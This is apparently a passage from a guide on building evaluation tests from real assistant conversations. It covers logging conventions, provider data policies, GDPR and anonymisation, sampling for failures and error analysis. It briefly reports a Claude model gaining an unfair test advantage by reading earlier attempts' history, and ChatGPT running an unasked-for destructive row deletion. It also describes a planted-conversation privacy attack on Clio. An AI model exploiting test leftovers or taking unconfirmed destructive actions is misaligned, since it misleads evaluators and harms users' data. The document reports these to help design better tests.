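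A ticket has no trace ID unless the shop adds one. The refund customer could open a ticket from the saved conversation, and the form could fill in the response ID automatically. If the customer phones instead, staff have to find the conversation by order number and date.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

Many teams use an existing log format instead of designing their own. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for recording what software does, so different monitoring tools can read the same records. In its terms, a span is the timed record of one operation, such as a model call or a search, and a trace consists of the spans from one interaction.

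OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover most of the fields in the refund record. They include separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded, as well as fields for settings, messages, tool arguments and tool results. Each retrieved document should have at least an ID and a relevance score. A shop that logged only this minimum would know that the search returned `returns-2025` but have no copy of the text.

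OpenTelemetry also advises tools to record instructions, messages and outputs only if developers opt in, because it considers them sensitive and often large. Tool results and retrieved documents are opt-in too. A team that installs a standard logging library and changes nothing can therefore see how long the refund answer took and how many tokens it used, but won't have the inputs needed to rerun it.

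Developers who want the content can store it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry considers the spans suitable mainly for testing environments. It recommends separate storage in production when the volume is high or the data is sensitive, because the team can then limit who sees the content. Separate storage also makes it easier for the shop to delete one customer's messages and keep the timings.

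Sampling can also leave complaints without a record. Many teams keep only a share of their traces to save money, and if the shop kept one in ten, it would have no record for 90% of complaints. OpenTelemetry advises running the step that uploads content to separate storage whether or not the system keeps the span.

The conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a software vendor's blog post, reports that the project moved them into their own repository in June 2026. On 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the old list of fields, now marks the current fields as moved. The list has fields for the version of an agent, the name of a prompt and the score from an evaluation, but none for the version of a prompt, so the shop would have to add one.

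The project has already renamed some fields, such as `gen_ai.system`, which became `gen_ai.provider.name`. A test program that looks for the old name would fail on new traces. Wang advises teams to pin the version they use and test the fields they actually produce.

### What a click on a rating button sends

If the shop builds its own rating button, the click goes to the shop's log. In ChatGPT and Claude, the click goes to the provider, usually with more data than the rating itself.

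According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. OpenAI does not train on Temporary Chats.

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule for personal accounts. When a user clicks a feedback button, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may use it for research and training. The five-year period took effect in October 2025, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The company unlinks the feedback from the user's ID before using it and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations.

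Anthropic's stored feedback leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user pasted it into the chat. This protects documents, but if Claude misread a file on Drive, the stored conversation will contain the wrong answer without the file needed to explain it. The shop would have the same problem if it logged the refund answer without the policy page.

The defaults for business customers are stricter. Neither company trains on their data unless they choose to share it, but Anthropic counts a rating as sharing. The commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* allows the same five-year storage of rated conversations, and training on them. Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can turn off the rating button. OpenAI explains that in its Playground, a page where developers try out its models, clicking thumbs-down can bring up an option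 to share the conversation so far, including uploaded files, if the organisation has enabled this.

The shop's own staff use these tools. If an engineer pastes the refund conversation into a provider's interface and clicks thumbs-down, the provider may keep the customer's messages for years.

The provider's copy also can't replace the shop's log. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days by default, with exceptions for legal and safety reasons. If a customer complained about an answer after six weeks, the provider's copy would normally be gone.

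### Purpose, retention and consent in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the shop's log if the shop sells to people in the EU, even if it is based elsewhere. The shop decides why and how to use the data, so it carries the main responsibility. It needs a legal basis for each use, such as consent or its own legitimate interest. The customer can withdraw consent at any time, and the shop has to weigh its legitimate interest against the customer's interests and rights.

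The law also requires an organisation to collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and not to reuse it in a way that is incompatible with them. The refund customer gave an order number to get a refund. Using the conversation to stop the assistant repeating its mistake is close to that purpose, but sending it to another company to train a general model is much further from it. Compatibility depends on factors such as how closely the two purposes are linked, what the customer could reasonably expect, how sensitive the data is and what safeguards apply. It is safer for the shop to say in its privacy notice that it uses conversations to test and repair the assistant.

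There is no fixed retention period. The shop may keep data that identifies people only as long as the purpose of keeping it requires, and must be able to justify the period it chooses. That period should be longer than the usual delay before a complaint. The refund complaint took nine days, but a warranty dispute may take months. One workable policy is to delete ordinary traces after, say, 90 days, and within that time turn the useful ones into test cases that contain no personal data.

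Permission also determines what a test set can represent. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, conversations by employees, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, for technical reasons.

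They note that their estimates best describe this filtered traffic. A new model might handle uploaded contracts badly, and these conversations would not show it. The shop has the same problem if customers who opt out ask different questions from those who don't. It can partly compensate by hand-writing tests for the missing situations.

### Can a customer delete a test?

Teams freeze a test set to compare scores over time, but the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, for example when they withdraw consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for using it. The organisation normally has a month to respond. The exception for scientific research and statistics applies only where erasure would make the work impossible or seriously impair it, which deleting one refund conversation out of hundreds is unlikely to do.

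If the customer has the right to erasure and the test case still identifies them, the shop has to delete or rewrite it, which changes the score. Suppose the assistant passes 45 of 50 cases, or 90%. After the shop deletes one failing case, the assistant passes 45 of 49, or 92%, although it hasn't improved. If the shop stores the result of every case and not just the total, it can recalculate the old score on the 49 remaining cases and compare scores on the same set.

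Copies of a customer's message also have to be deleted. If developers keep test cases alongside the program's code, the version history still contains the message after someone deletes the file. Copies may also exist in logs of test runs, in examples inside an LLM judge's prompt and on engineers' laptops. Deletion is easier if customers' text is kept in one separate store and the code contains only a reference to it.

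Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that when someone deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days and leaves it out of future training, but the data stays in models it has already trained. Data is easier to erase from a test set because each case is a separate record.

If the shop has removed the customer's name from a test case, it may not be able to find that case when the customer asks for deletion. The GDPR doesn't require an organisation to keep identifying data just to answer such requests, but this helps only if the shop can't identify the customer. If the original trace is still in the log, a text search will match the test case to it and so to the customer.

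### Removing, rewriting or aggregating

Data falls outside the GDPR if nobody could reasonably identify a person from it. The simplest way to attempt this is to remove names and account numbers, which keeps the conversation close to the original. Williams and colleagues automatically removed account identifiers and other identifying information before using any conversation, and published only totals and comparisons. They give no error rate for the removal in their main text.

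Experience with public data suggests that anonymization misses some details. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that WildChat's anonymized conversations still included sensitive chats that its publishers later removed. Anyone who had downloaded an earlier copy could still have them.

Removal can also break a test. If the program replaces order number A-1043 in the customer's message but not in the recorded tool call, the lookup no longer matches the message. Each value has to get the same replacement throughout the trace.

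Rewriting goes further by replacing details the test doesn't need. The refund test needs the 45 days, the shop as seller, both policy pages and a question about a refund, but the shop can invent the customer's name, order number and exact words. It can also shift the dates, as long as it moves the policy pages' dates by the same amount. Otherwise the invented delivery might be dated last year, when the 60-day limit was correct. After rewriting, the shop should run the case against the faulty version of the assistant to check that the assistant still fails in the same way.

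A language model can do the rewriting, but it may keep more detail than the team expects. Annamalai and colleagues gave four families of models 100 invented medical conversations and asked for short summaries without personally identifying information. Depending on the model, the summaries still contained the disease in 39% to 73% of cases and the person's age in 2% to 44%. Including the disease isn't always a failure to follow the instruction, because a disease alone doesn't identify anyone, but together with an age and a few symptoms it may be enough for an acquaintance to recognise the person.

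The most cautious approach is to keep only aggregates, as in Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model then describes each remaining group, again without private details, and another check removes descriptions that still contain them. Analysts see only the remaining descriptions.

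Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no groups with private data. But they offer no formal guarantee of privacy, because mathematical methods of protecting it are hard to apply to free text.

The summaries from the medical experiment came from a copy of Clio that Annamalai and colleagues built to attack. They imagined an attacker who knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and who can add conversations to the data and read the published descriptions. With Claude models in the system and 1,000 other conversations in the data, the attacker named the right disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% by guessing from the known facts. With 100,000 other conversations and five known symptoms, a more careful version of the attack named a disease for only 2% of targets but was right every time. These tests left out Clio's final check, which the researchers examined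 separately and found unreliable.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk and described further protections it was considering. It has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights, and its *Enabling independent research* describes a 2026 pilot in which three outside institutions used the system to study Claude usage. The company commissioned another privacy audit, whose testers could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider outsiders who know a study's design and plant conversations to exploit it. Both findings can be true, because they concern different attackers. A company that keeps its group descriptions internal gives such an attacker much less information than one that publishes them.

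The main drawback of aggregates for building tests is that they keep little of each conversation. From a description such as "customers asking about returns after the deadline", the shop could learn that the topic is common, but not that the assistant had been reading last year's policy. It would also have no conversation to rerun.

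## How are failures found among thousands of conversations?

Suppose the shop's assistant handles 100,000 conversations in a month. Reading them all at two minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours, so the team has to pick a few hundred. Flagged conversations, meaning those with a thumbs-down, a ticket or an angry reply, are the natural place to start, but a team that reads only these will miss most of the failures, even though it will find many faults.

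### What flagged conversations leave out

Say 1% of the conversations, or 1,000, have a flag. An engineer reads 100 of them, chosen at random, and finds 30 failures. The engineer also reads 100 random conversations from the 99,000 without a flag and finds 2. Flagged conversations produce 15 times as many failures per conversation read, but there are 99 times as many unflagged ones:

- Flagged: 30% of 1,000 is 300 failures.
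- Unflagged: 2% of 99,000 is 1,980 failures.
- Together: 2,280 failures in 100,000 conversations, or about 2.3%.

About 87% of the failures (1,980 of 2,280) are in conversations that nobody flagged. Pooling the 200 conversations would have given a failure rate of 16% (32 of 200), which is seven times too high.

In this calculation, each flagged conversation the engineer read counts as 10, and each unflagged one counts as 990. The 2.3% therefore depends heavily on the two failures found among the unflagged conversations. Finding 2 failures in 100 is consistent with a true rate of about 0.2% to 7% in that group (the 95% confidence interval). That puts the overall rate between roughly 0.5% and 7%, and the share of failures outside the flagged set between 45% and 96%. If the engineer read 1,000 unflagged conversations and found 20 failures, the range for the overall rate would shrink to about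 1.5% to 3.3%.

If a search of 100 conversations finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be 3%. Meta's *Prevalence metric* describes the same difficulty in measuring how often people see posts that break its rules. For the rarest violations, Meta can estimate only an upper limit.

Pinterest uses a finer version of this weighting, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). A program gives each item a risk score, and the system is more likely to draw items with high scores and many views. Each drawn item then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. A small constant keeps every item's chance above zero, so the sample can still include violations with low risk scores. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) explains a similar method at YouTube.

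Pinterest has run its system daily for over a year, and the measured rate of violations correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. If the same is true of the shop, fewer complaints in a month may not mean fewer bad answers.

Dobi and colleagues also report the effective size of a weighted sample, which is the number of randomly chosen conversations that would give an equally precise estimate. The usual formula divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. For the engineer's 200 conversations, the effective size is about 102. The 100 flagged conversations hardly improve the estimate of the overall rate, but they are worth reading because they contain 30 faults to study.

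### How many real failures go unflagged?

The shop's numbers are invented, but Potts and Sudhof (2026) give an estimate from real conversations in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English WildChat conversations, and it marked 62,557 as containing a failure. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these, the failure was visible in 12%, and 9% were mixed. Failures with no overt sign included confident wrong answers that the user accepted and plausible answers to a question the user hadn't asked.

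The 79% invisible share is probably too high for most products. The most common type of invisible failure was the user leaving abruptly, which is as ambiguous here as in the Cider Chat study. Only one user message appeared in 63% of the conversations, and among longer conversations the invisible share was 50%.

Two models agreed closely on the labels (kappa 0.84) when both worked from the same short report of signals in each conversation, but their agreement was 0.62 when they read the conversations instead. Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the questions again. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, which was almost inevitable because these were single questions with no user reply.

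### Which other conversations to read

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating AI products, compare five ways of choosing conversations. Here they are, from the most exploratory to the most targeted, as Husain and Shankar (2025) rank them in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, with examples from the shop:

| Method | What the shop would read | Weakness |
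| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Any 100 conversations | A small batch can miss rare faults |
| Clusters | A few from each group of similar conversations | Depends on what the grouping treats as similar |
| Extreme values | The slowest, or those with the most tool calls | An extreme may have nothing to do with quality |
| Model flags | Those that a model marks as likely failures | Favours faults the model already knows how to find |
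| User feedback | Thumbs-down and tickets | Misses what users don't report |

They advise a new team to explore first and rely more on signals as it learns, but to keep some random conversations in every batch. Otherwise the team will keep finding the kinds of failure it already knows about.

Small groups of users need their own sample. If 1% of the shop's conversations concern outside sellers, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none (0.99¹⁰⁰). The engineer can read 30 conversations from that group, then weight the group at 1% when calculating the overall failure rate. The same applies to customers who write in another language or use a new feature.

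Clustering conversations by retrieved page would make an outdated refund policy easy to spot, because the questions the assistant answered after reading it would be grouped together. Clustering by topic would mix them with refund questions answered using the current policy.

Conversation length can also help a team find failures. Among the conversations contributed to *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants reported failure in 30% of those with a follow-up message and 12% of those without. Failed conversations averaged 6.1 user messages, compared with 3.1 for successful ones. By these figures, about a fifth of the reported failures were in conversations with a single user message, and a team that read only long conversations would miss them. Length also depends on the task, and 80% of coding conversations had a follow-up, so a team should compare lengths within one kind of task.

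### Error analysis, step by step

Error analysis means reading traces and building a list of failure categories from what goes wrong. In *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) adapt it from methods social scientists use to analyse interviews.

A reviewer reads each trace and writes a short, plain note about any problem. The reviewer should know the subject, so at the shop this could be someone from customer service who knows the returns policy. Beginners should note only the first failure in each trace, because it often causes later ones.

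ChatPRD gives an example from Nurture Boss, which makes an assistant for apartment rentals. A user asked, "What's up to four month rent?" The assistant took this as a question about special offers instead of asking what the user meant, and the misunderstanding shaped the rest of the conversation. A reviewer who noted only the last bad reply would have missed the cause.

In the refund trace, the first failure was the search result, not the wrong limit. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends a counterfactual test to separate a cause from a symptom. The reviewer asks whether the later faults would have disappeared if the earlier step had gone right.

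The reviewer then groups notes that describe the same kind of failure. For example, "quoted 60 days from the 2025 page", "used the old delivery charges" and "gave last Christmas's opening hours" could all go under "outdated document". A team that starts from generic labels such as "hallucination" might group these notes with an invented discount code, which needs a different fix.

A language model can suggest the groups, but someone should check them by sorting the notes by hand. *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader* (Bakshi, 2025) describes a lesson in which ChatGPT's first list of groups left out cases where the assistant should have called a tool and didn't.

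**Review can stop when new traces no longer change the failure categories.** Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, recommend reviewing at least 100 traces and continuing as long as new ones reveal or change categories. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of security flaws in code written by AI agents, stopped after two consecutive batches of 50 traces produced no new category. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) coded 150 failed attempts and needed no categories beyond those refined in a first stage.

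This stopping rule works well for common failures. If a kind of failure occurs in 3% of conversations, a random sample of 100 has only a 5% chance of missing it. If it occurs in 1%, the chance is 37%. If all the traces come from the flagged set, reviewers who run out of new categories still learn nothing about the faults that customers don't notice.

**Count and rank.** The engineer's 32 failures might sort like this:

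| Failure category | Among 100 flagged | Among 100 unflagged | Estimated monthly total | Harm to the customer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Didn't pass the customer to a person | 14 | 0 | 140 | Delay and annoyance |
| Outdated document | 9 | 1 | 1,080 | A refused parcel and lost postage |
| Wrong date calculated | 7 | 0 | 70 | A missed delivery |
| Ignored an outside seller's policy | 0 | 1 | 990 | A refused parcel and lost postage |

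The missing handover ranks first by raw count, but after weighting it drops to third and "outdated document" ranks first. The fourth category doesn't appear in any flagged conversation, and its estimate is based on a single conversation. So before building anything, the engineer should search the log for questions about outside sellers and read perhaps 50 of them.

The ranking also has to account for harm, because a rare fault that costs customers money can matter more than a common one that irritates them. The study of security flaws rated each case as critical, high, medium or low. A shop could do the same, or multiply the estimated number of cases by the cost of each.

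### A worked case, and how much a model can do

Nurture Boss's founder and his team went through these steps in a spreadsheet with one row per conversation. Husain (2025), in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, reports that a model grouped their notes into categories, three of which made up over 60% of the problems: awkward conversation flow, failure to hand over to a person, and trouble with rescheduling. When users wrote things like "two weeks from now", the assistant handled the date correctly 33% of the time. The team wrote tests for those cases, and the success rate rose to 95%.

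The case shows how a vague sense that the assistant is bad at scheduling can become a specific, measurable fault. It is weak evidence that the method works in general, because Husain doesn't say how many conversations the percentages are based on or compare the results with those of a team that worked differently.

Reviewers can now share much of the reading with a model. Husain and Shankar advise people to annotate the first 30 traces alone, because a model's early suggestions can bias their judgment. After that, a coding agent can search the remaining traces for similar failures while the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool by Shankar that updates the categories as the reviewer writes notes, checks earlier traces for each new pattern and picks the next traces to read.

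*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes a method in which models build categories from a system's own traces. The method keeps a set of categories only if independent annotators apply it consistently to traces not used to build it. On a benchmark of expert-labelled agent traces, these categories matched the experts' labels better than the benchmark's own handmade list did.

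This weakens the case for writing every category by hand, but the comparison used a list made for a benchmark, not one written by someone who knows a particular product. A model could not work out from the shop's traces that outside sellers set their own returns policies unless someone had written that down.

Failure categories go out of date as the product changes. hamel.dev's *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) recommends repeating the analysis after a new feature, a prompt change or a model switch, with at least 100 fresh traces each time. It also suggests reading 10 to 20 traces a week between rounds, mainly unusual ones.

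### Searching for conversations that turned sour

Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI used reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood got worse. The models then considered whether ChatGPT did something that could have caused the change, quoted the evidence and grouped similar cases.

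Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro, a small program that runs inside a spreadsheet, to delete certain data. The user didn't make clear whether to delete only some cells or entire rows, and ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted entire rows without asking which they meant or offering a backup. The user ran it and wrote back, surprised and annoyed, that it had deleted all their data.

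Sheahan notes that this fault would have been hard to detect without the user's reply. The code fit one reading of the request, so someone checking only the code could easily have passed it. Sheahan classes the case as a minor violation because the rule ChatGPT broke was about stating assumptions and asking for clarification. But the user lost their data, so a team that ranked failures by how badly they broke a rule would rank this one too low.

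Doubling the odds is a modest gain compared with the shop example, where flagged conversations were 15 times as likely to contain a failure. If the mood worsened in 10% of conversations, and violations were twice as common there, the other 90% would still contain 82% of all violations. Sheahan gives no absolute rates, so the real split is unknown. A change in mood can also lead to a largely unrelated problem. The system caught a possible gift-card scam because the user's pleas for money looked like distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

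Sheahan also tested how well different models did this work on real and deliberately provoked conversations that human experts had labeled for severity. GPT-5 did better than OpenAI's older o3 model, which did better than o1. The stronger models found more of the real problems without raising more false alarms, and their 0-to-7 severity scores were closer to the experts'.

The test set contained a larger share of failures than real traffic does, so more of a model's flags will be wrong in use than in the test. Suppose a model catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good conversations. If half the conversations in the test set are failures, 94% of its flags are correct. At the shop's failure rate of 2.3%, only about 27% are, so someone has to read the conversations it flags. That still takes much less reading than searching at random, where only about one conversation in 43 is a failure.

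### From a category to a cause

A team can know what goes wrong and still not know what to change. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Seventeen collected user feedback, and seventeen had trouble turning their evaluation results into improvements.

Some results were too vague to act on. A tester told one team that its chatbot seemed patronising, but the team couldn't tell from this whether to change the tone, persona, reply length or order of the conversation. Other results were precise but could have had several causes. A low score might come from the prompt, the search step, the model or its settings, and one interviewee asked, "Which dials do I change?" Another couldn't get colleagues to say what they would do if answers scored 0.5 for being based on the supplied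 documents. When findings arrived late in development, some teams released the product anyway.

A stored trace can help locate the cause of a failure. For the refund complaint, the engineer can rerun the conversation with the current policy page in place of the old one, changing nothing else. If the answer is now correct, the search step was at fault. If it still gives 60 days, the engineer keeps the current page and tries a different prompt, then a different model. Over many failures, the team can count how often each step was at fault, as *Improve agentic performance with evals and error analysis part 2* recommends, and work first on the step with the highest count.

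From the teams that coped better, van der Maden and colleagues drew three pieces of advice:

- Plan for evaluation while designing the product. For each component, write down its most likely failure, how the team would notice it and what the team could adjust. For the shop's search step, that might be "returns an expired page", "refund disputes" and "filter by date".
- Keep a shared record of what people notice and what each change did, and review it regularly. Some teams met for 30 minutes a week to update their criteria, and asked experts to explain why an answer was wrong as well as marking it wrong. One team said its records had saved it weeks.
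- Change one thing at a time, measure the effect, and write down whether the team kept the change.

The researchers recruited interviewees through professional networks, so the interviews show that the problem is common among people who already care about evaluation, but not how common it is across the industry. The evidence for the advice is weaker because it relies on teams' own accounts, and nobody compared teams that followed the advice with teams that didn't.

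Changing one thing at a time also works less well when an answer has two separate faults. If the search returns the old page and the prompt also contains the old 60-day limit, fixing either one alone may leave the answer wrong. A team that undoes every change with no visible effect would then discard a correct repair. When the trace shows a real fault, the engineer should keep the repair and look for the second fault.

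## How does a complaint become a test case?

The engineer who traced the refund complaint to last year's policy page still needs a test that puts every later version of the assistant in the same situation and checks whether it does the right thing. The trace records only one wrong answer. Most of the work is choosing what to keep from the trace and stating what a right answer is.

### Reproducing the failure

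The engineer starts by asking the customer's question again, using release 212, prompt 37 and a clock set to 14 October 2026. The assistant promises a refund in all five runs.

The engineer would learn little from a single run, because outputs vary. If the assistant got this question wrong one time in ten, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing no failure in five runs. The engineer would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the failure doesn't recur, the engineer should first look for missing state, such as the date or the old page.

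Every run also has to start from the same clean state. Anthropic found that in some internal tests Claude had an unfair advantage because it could read the version history left by earlier attempts. At the shop, if one run booked a refund in the test copy of the order system, the next run would start with that refund already on the order.

### Is it a defect?

A reproduced answer may still not be a fault. Langfuse's *Turn user feedback on AI responses into evaluation datasets* warns that some negative ratings are about speed or tone, and advises reading a sample before adding anything to a dataset. The shop's complaints fall into roughly these groups:

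| Kind of complaint | Example | What the team writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defect | The assistant promised a refund after 45 days | A test that requires the right answer |
| Ambiguous request | A customer with two orders asks "Can I send it back?" and the assistant picks the wrong one | A test that passes if the assistant asks which order, or covers both |
| Personal preference | "Stop apologising all the time" | No test, unless many customers want the same thing or this one had already asked |
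| Misuse | Someone pretends to be the shop's manager, demands a refund and clicks thumbs-down when the assistant declines | A test that requires the assistant to keep declining |

Complaints about ambiguous requests are the hardest to sort, because the assistant's reading may have been reasonable. The harm done by a wrong guess can determine whether the assistant should have asked first. If it looks up the wrong order, the customer can correct it in one message. If it cancels the wrong order, it should have asked. ChatGPT should also have asked in the case of the user whose macro deleted entire rows.

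Some complaints are about the shop rather than the assistant. If the assistant correctly states the 30-day rule and the customer thinks the rule is too strict, the complaint is for whoever sets the policy, and the assistant's answer should stay as it is.

### Cutting the input and freezing the rest

The refund answer was the third in its conversation. Suppose the first two were about a discount code and gift wrapping. The engineer deletes those two exchanges and runs the refund question five more times. The assistant still promises a refund, so the engineer leaves them out of the test case. Then the engineer removes the old policy page from the index, and all five answers are correct. The page is needed to reproduce the failure, so the engineer puts it back.

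After each cut, the engineer has to check that the assistant still makes the same mistake. Without the order number, for example, the assistant would ask for it and never reach the refund question. The test would still fail, but for a reason unrelated to the policy page.

Combining a long conversation into one question can make the fault disappear. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on conversations in which users' requirements build up or change. For cases that a model consistently failed, it also put all the user's facts and the final question into a single prompt, and a substantial share of the failures turned into passes. If a customer gave the delivery date in one message and asked for the refund four messages later, the test should keep the messages in between.

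The engineer then freezes everything the answer depends on, so that the test still checks the same thing next year. The frozen items are the clock, the result of the order lookup and a copy of the search index with both years' pages. The copy should contain the shop's whole index, because almost any search would find the right page if there were only two. The search itself still runs live on this copy.

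### Stating what a good answer contains

In the finished test case below, the engineer has invented the order number and the customer's wording, so it contains no personal text.

```
id: refund-outdated-policy-01
failure_category: outdated document
source_trace: t-8841
clock: 2026-10-14 10:12

question: "Order A-2207 came at the end of August.
           Can I still get my money back?"

state:
  search_index: copy of 2026-10-14
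                (includes returns-2025 and returns-2026)
  get_order(A-2207): arrived 2026-08-30, seller "shop"

answer_must:
  - decline the refund
  - give the limit as 30 days from delivery
answer_must_not:
  - give 60 days as the current limit
after_the_run:
  - the order system has no new refund for A-2207

reference_answer: "I'm sorry, but we can only refund orders
  within 30 days of delivery, and yours arrived 45 days ago."
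runs: 5
```

The reference answer is a known good answer, and it should come from someone who knows the policy. Langfuse's tool can copy a rated conversation into a dataset in one step. Its guide warns against using the old output as the expected output, because the customer disliked it. When nobody has written a correction, the guide advises leaving the expected output empty.

The reference answer mainly serves to check the test. The engineer gives the grader the reference answer, which should pass, and then the answer the customer received, which should fail. If the grader rejects the reference answer, the grader or the criterion is wrong. A new version of the application doesn't have to match the reference answer's wording. Langfuse's sample code passes an output only if it contains the corrected reply word for word, but the guide calls this blunt.

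Anthropic advises grading what the assistant produced rather than the steps it took, because agents often find valid routes that the test's author didn't foresee. The refund test therefore doesn't require the search to return `returns-2026`, since a later version of the assistant might get the limit from a database and still be right. The test does check the order system, because an assistant could decline the refund in its message and book one anyway.

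Everything the grader checks should also follow from what the assistant can see. In one audited benchmark, the task was to write a script, with no instructions on where to save it, but the grader checked only one particular place. At the shop, it would be just as unfair to require an offer of store credit if no document mentions it.

### Failing before, passing after

The engineer now runs the case on the old version and on the repaired one. The two results together show whether the test works:

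| Old version | Repaired version | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fails | Passes | The test captures the fault and the repair works |
| Fails | Fails | The repair doesn't work, or the test rejects good answers |
| Passes | Passes | The test lacks something that triggered the fault, such as the old page |
| Passes | Fails | The repair broke something, or the criterion is the wrong way round |

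A team that writes the test after the repair and doesn't run it on the old version can't tell whether the test catches the fault or passes everything. The team therefore has to keep the old version runnable, with its prompt and settings.

### Variants and opposite cases

One case covers one wording and one date. The engineer adds some relatives:

| Case | Right answer | Why include it |
| --- | --- | --- |
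| Arrived 45 days ago | Decline | The original complaint |
| Arrived 31 days ago | Decline | Just past the limit |
| Arrived 30 days ago | Refund | The last day that counts |
| Arrived 20 days ago | Refund | Catches an assistant that refuses everyone |
| Warranty claim on last year's purchase | Apply last year's terms | Catches a repair that hides every old page |

The 20-day case matters because a team can fix the original complaint badly. If the engineer added "Never promise refunds" to the prompt, the 45-day case would pass, but customers who were owed refunds would be denied them. Anthropic warns that one-sided tests lead to one-sided improvement, a lesson it learned while testing when Claude should search the web. The 20-day case will normally pass on both the old and repaired versions, but it is still useful because it would fail if the fix overcorrected.

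Some variants add almost nothing. For example, an order that arrived 65 days ago is too late under both policies, so the case exposes the fault only if the answer must also state the correct limit.

Variants can distort the total score. If one complaint about refunds produces ten cases in a suite of 50, refunds make up a fifth of the score, regardless of their share of customers' problems. The team can avoid this by scoring the ten cases as a group.

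### Anthropic's rules of thumb

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 cases from real failures because each release of a young product tends to bring large improvements. In a suite of 30 cases, a rise from 12 passes to 24 is easy to see, but a rise from 24 to 26 could be luck. A mature product, where most changes are small, needs a larger and harder suite.

Another of its rules is that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on an answer. The shop could have two customer service staff separately mark the same ten refund answers. If they disagree, the shop may not have settled its policy. One might count the 30 days from delivery and the other from the day the customer opened the parcel at a collection point. Rewording the test won't help until someone at the shop decides which date counts.

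The third rule concerns cases that nothing ever passes. Anthropic finds that when the strongest models never pass a test over many runs, the test is usually broken. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce scientific results, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%.

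The refund test also scores 0% at first, as it should, because it runs on the faulty version. The reference answer passes, so the grader isn't causing the failure. But if the engineer had copied the index without this year's page, every version would fail and the reference answer would still pass, so it also helps to check that the frozen documents contain the facts the answer needs. These rules come from the experience of Anthropic and its customers, and Anthropic reports no experiment comparing teams that followed them with teams that didn't.

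### When the user is wrong, or nobody knows the answer

Suppose an assistant tells a customer 30 days. The customer replies, "No, it's 60 days, it says so on my leaflet", and then files a complaint. The engineer has to check the claim against the policy, because a confident customer can be wrong. Here the leaflet is from last year and the assistant was right. The complaint can still become a useful test, in which the customer insists on 60 days and the assistant has to stick to 30 politely. The test would catch a later version that gives in under pressure.

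Other complaints have no known right answer. Suppose a customer's parcel got wet on a neighbour's doorstep, the assistant refused a refund, and the policy doesn't mention neighbours. Someone at the shop has to decide the rule before the team can test whether the assistant makes the right refund decision. Until then, the team can test that the assistant doesn't invent a rule and that it offers to pass the customer to a person. For matters of taste, such as which tent to buy, the team may only ever be able to test the parts with a definite answer, for example that the recommended tent exists, is in stock and fits the number of people the customer gave.

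### Long conversations

Some complaints come at the end of a long exchange. For example, a customer spends ten messages arranging to swap a jacket, and the assistant books the wrong size. The customer's seventh message was "Yes, the second one", referring to a list the assistant had offered. A new version of the assistant may not offer a list, and then the recorded reply would refer to nothing.

Teams have three ways around this. They can fix the history up to the failing turn and let the new version write only the next answer. They can replay the customer's recorded messages while the new version writes all the answers. Or they can use a simulated user, which is a second model that plays the customer, with a goal and some facts, and reacts to whatever the assistant writes. Chen and colleagues compared all three on the same 200 combinations of model and scenario:

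| Method | What stays from the old conversation | Main weakness | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed history | Both sides, up to the last answer | The old version's words influence the new one | 32.5% |
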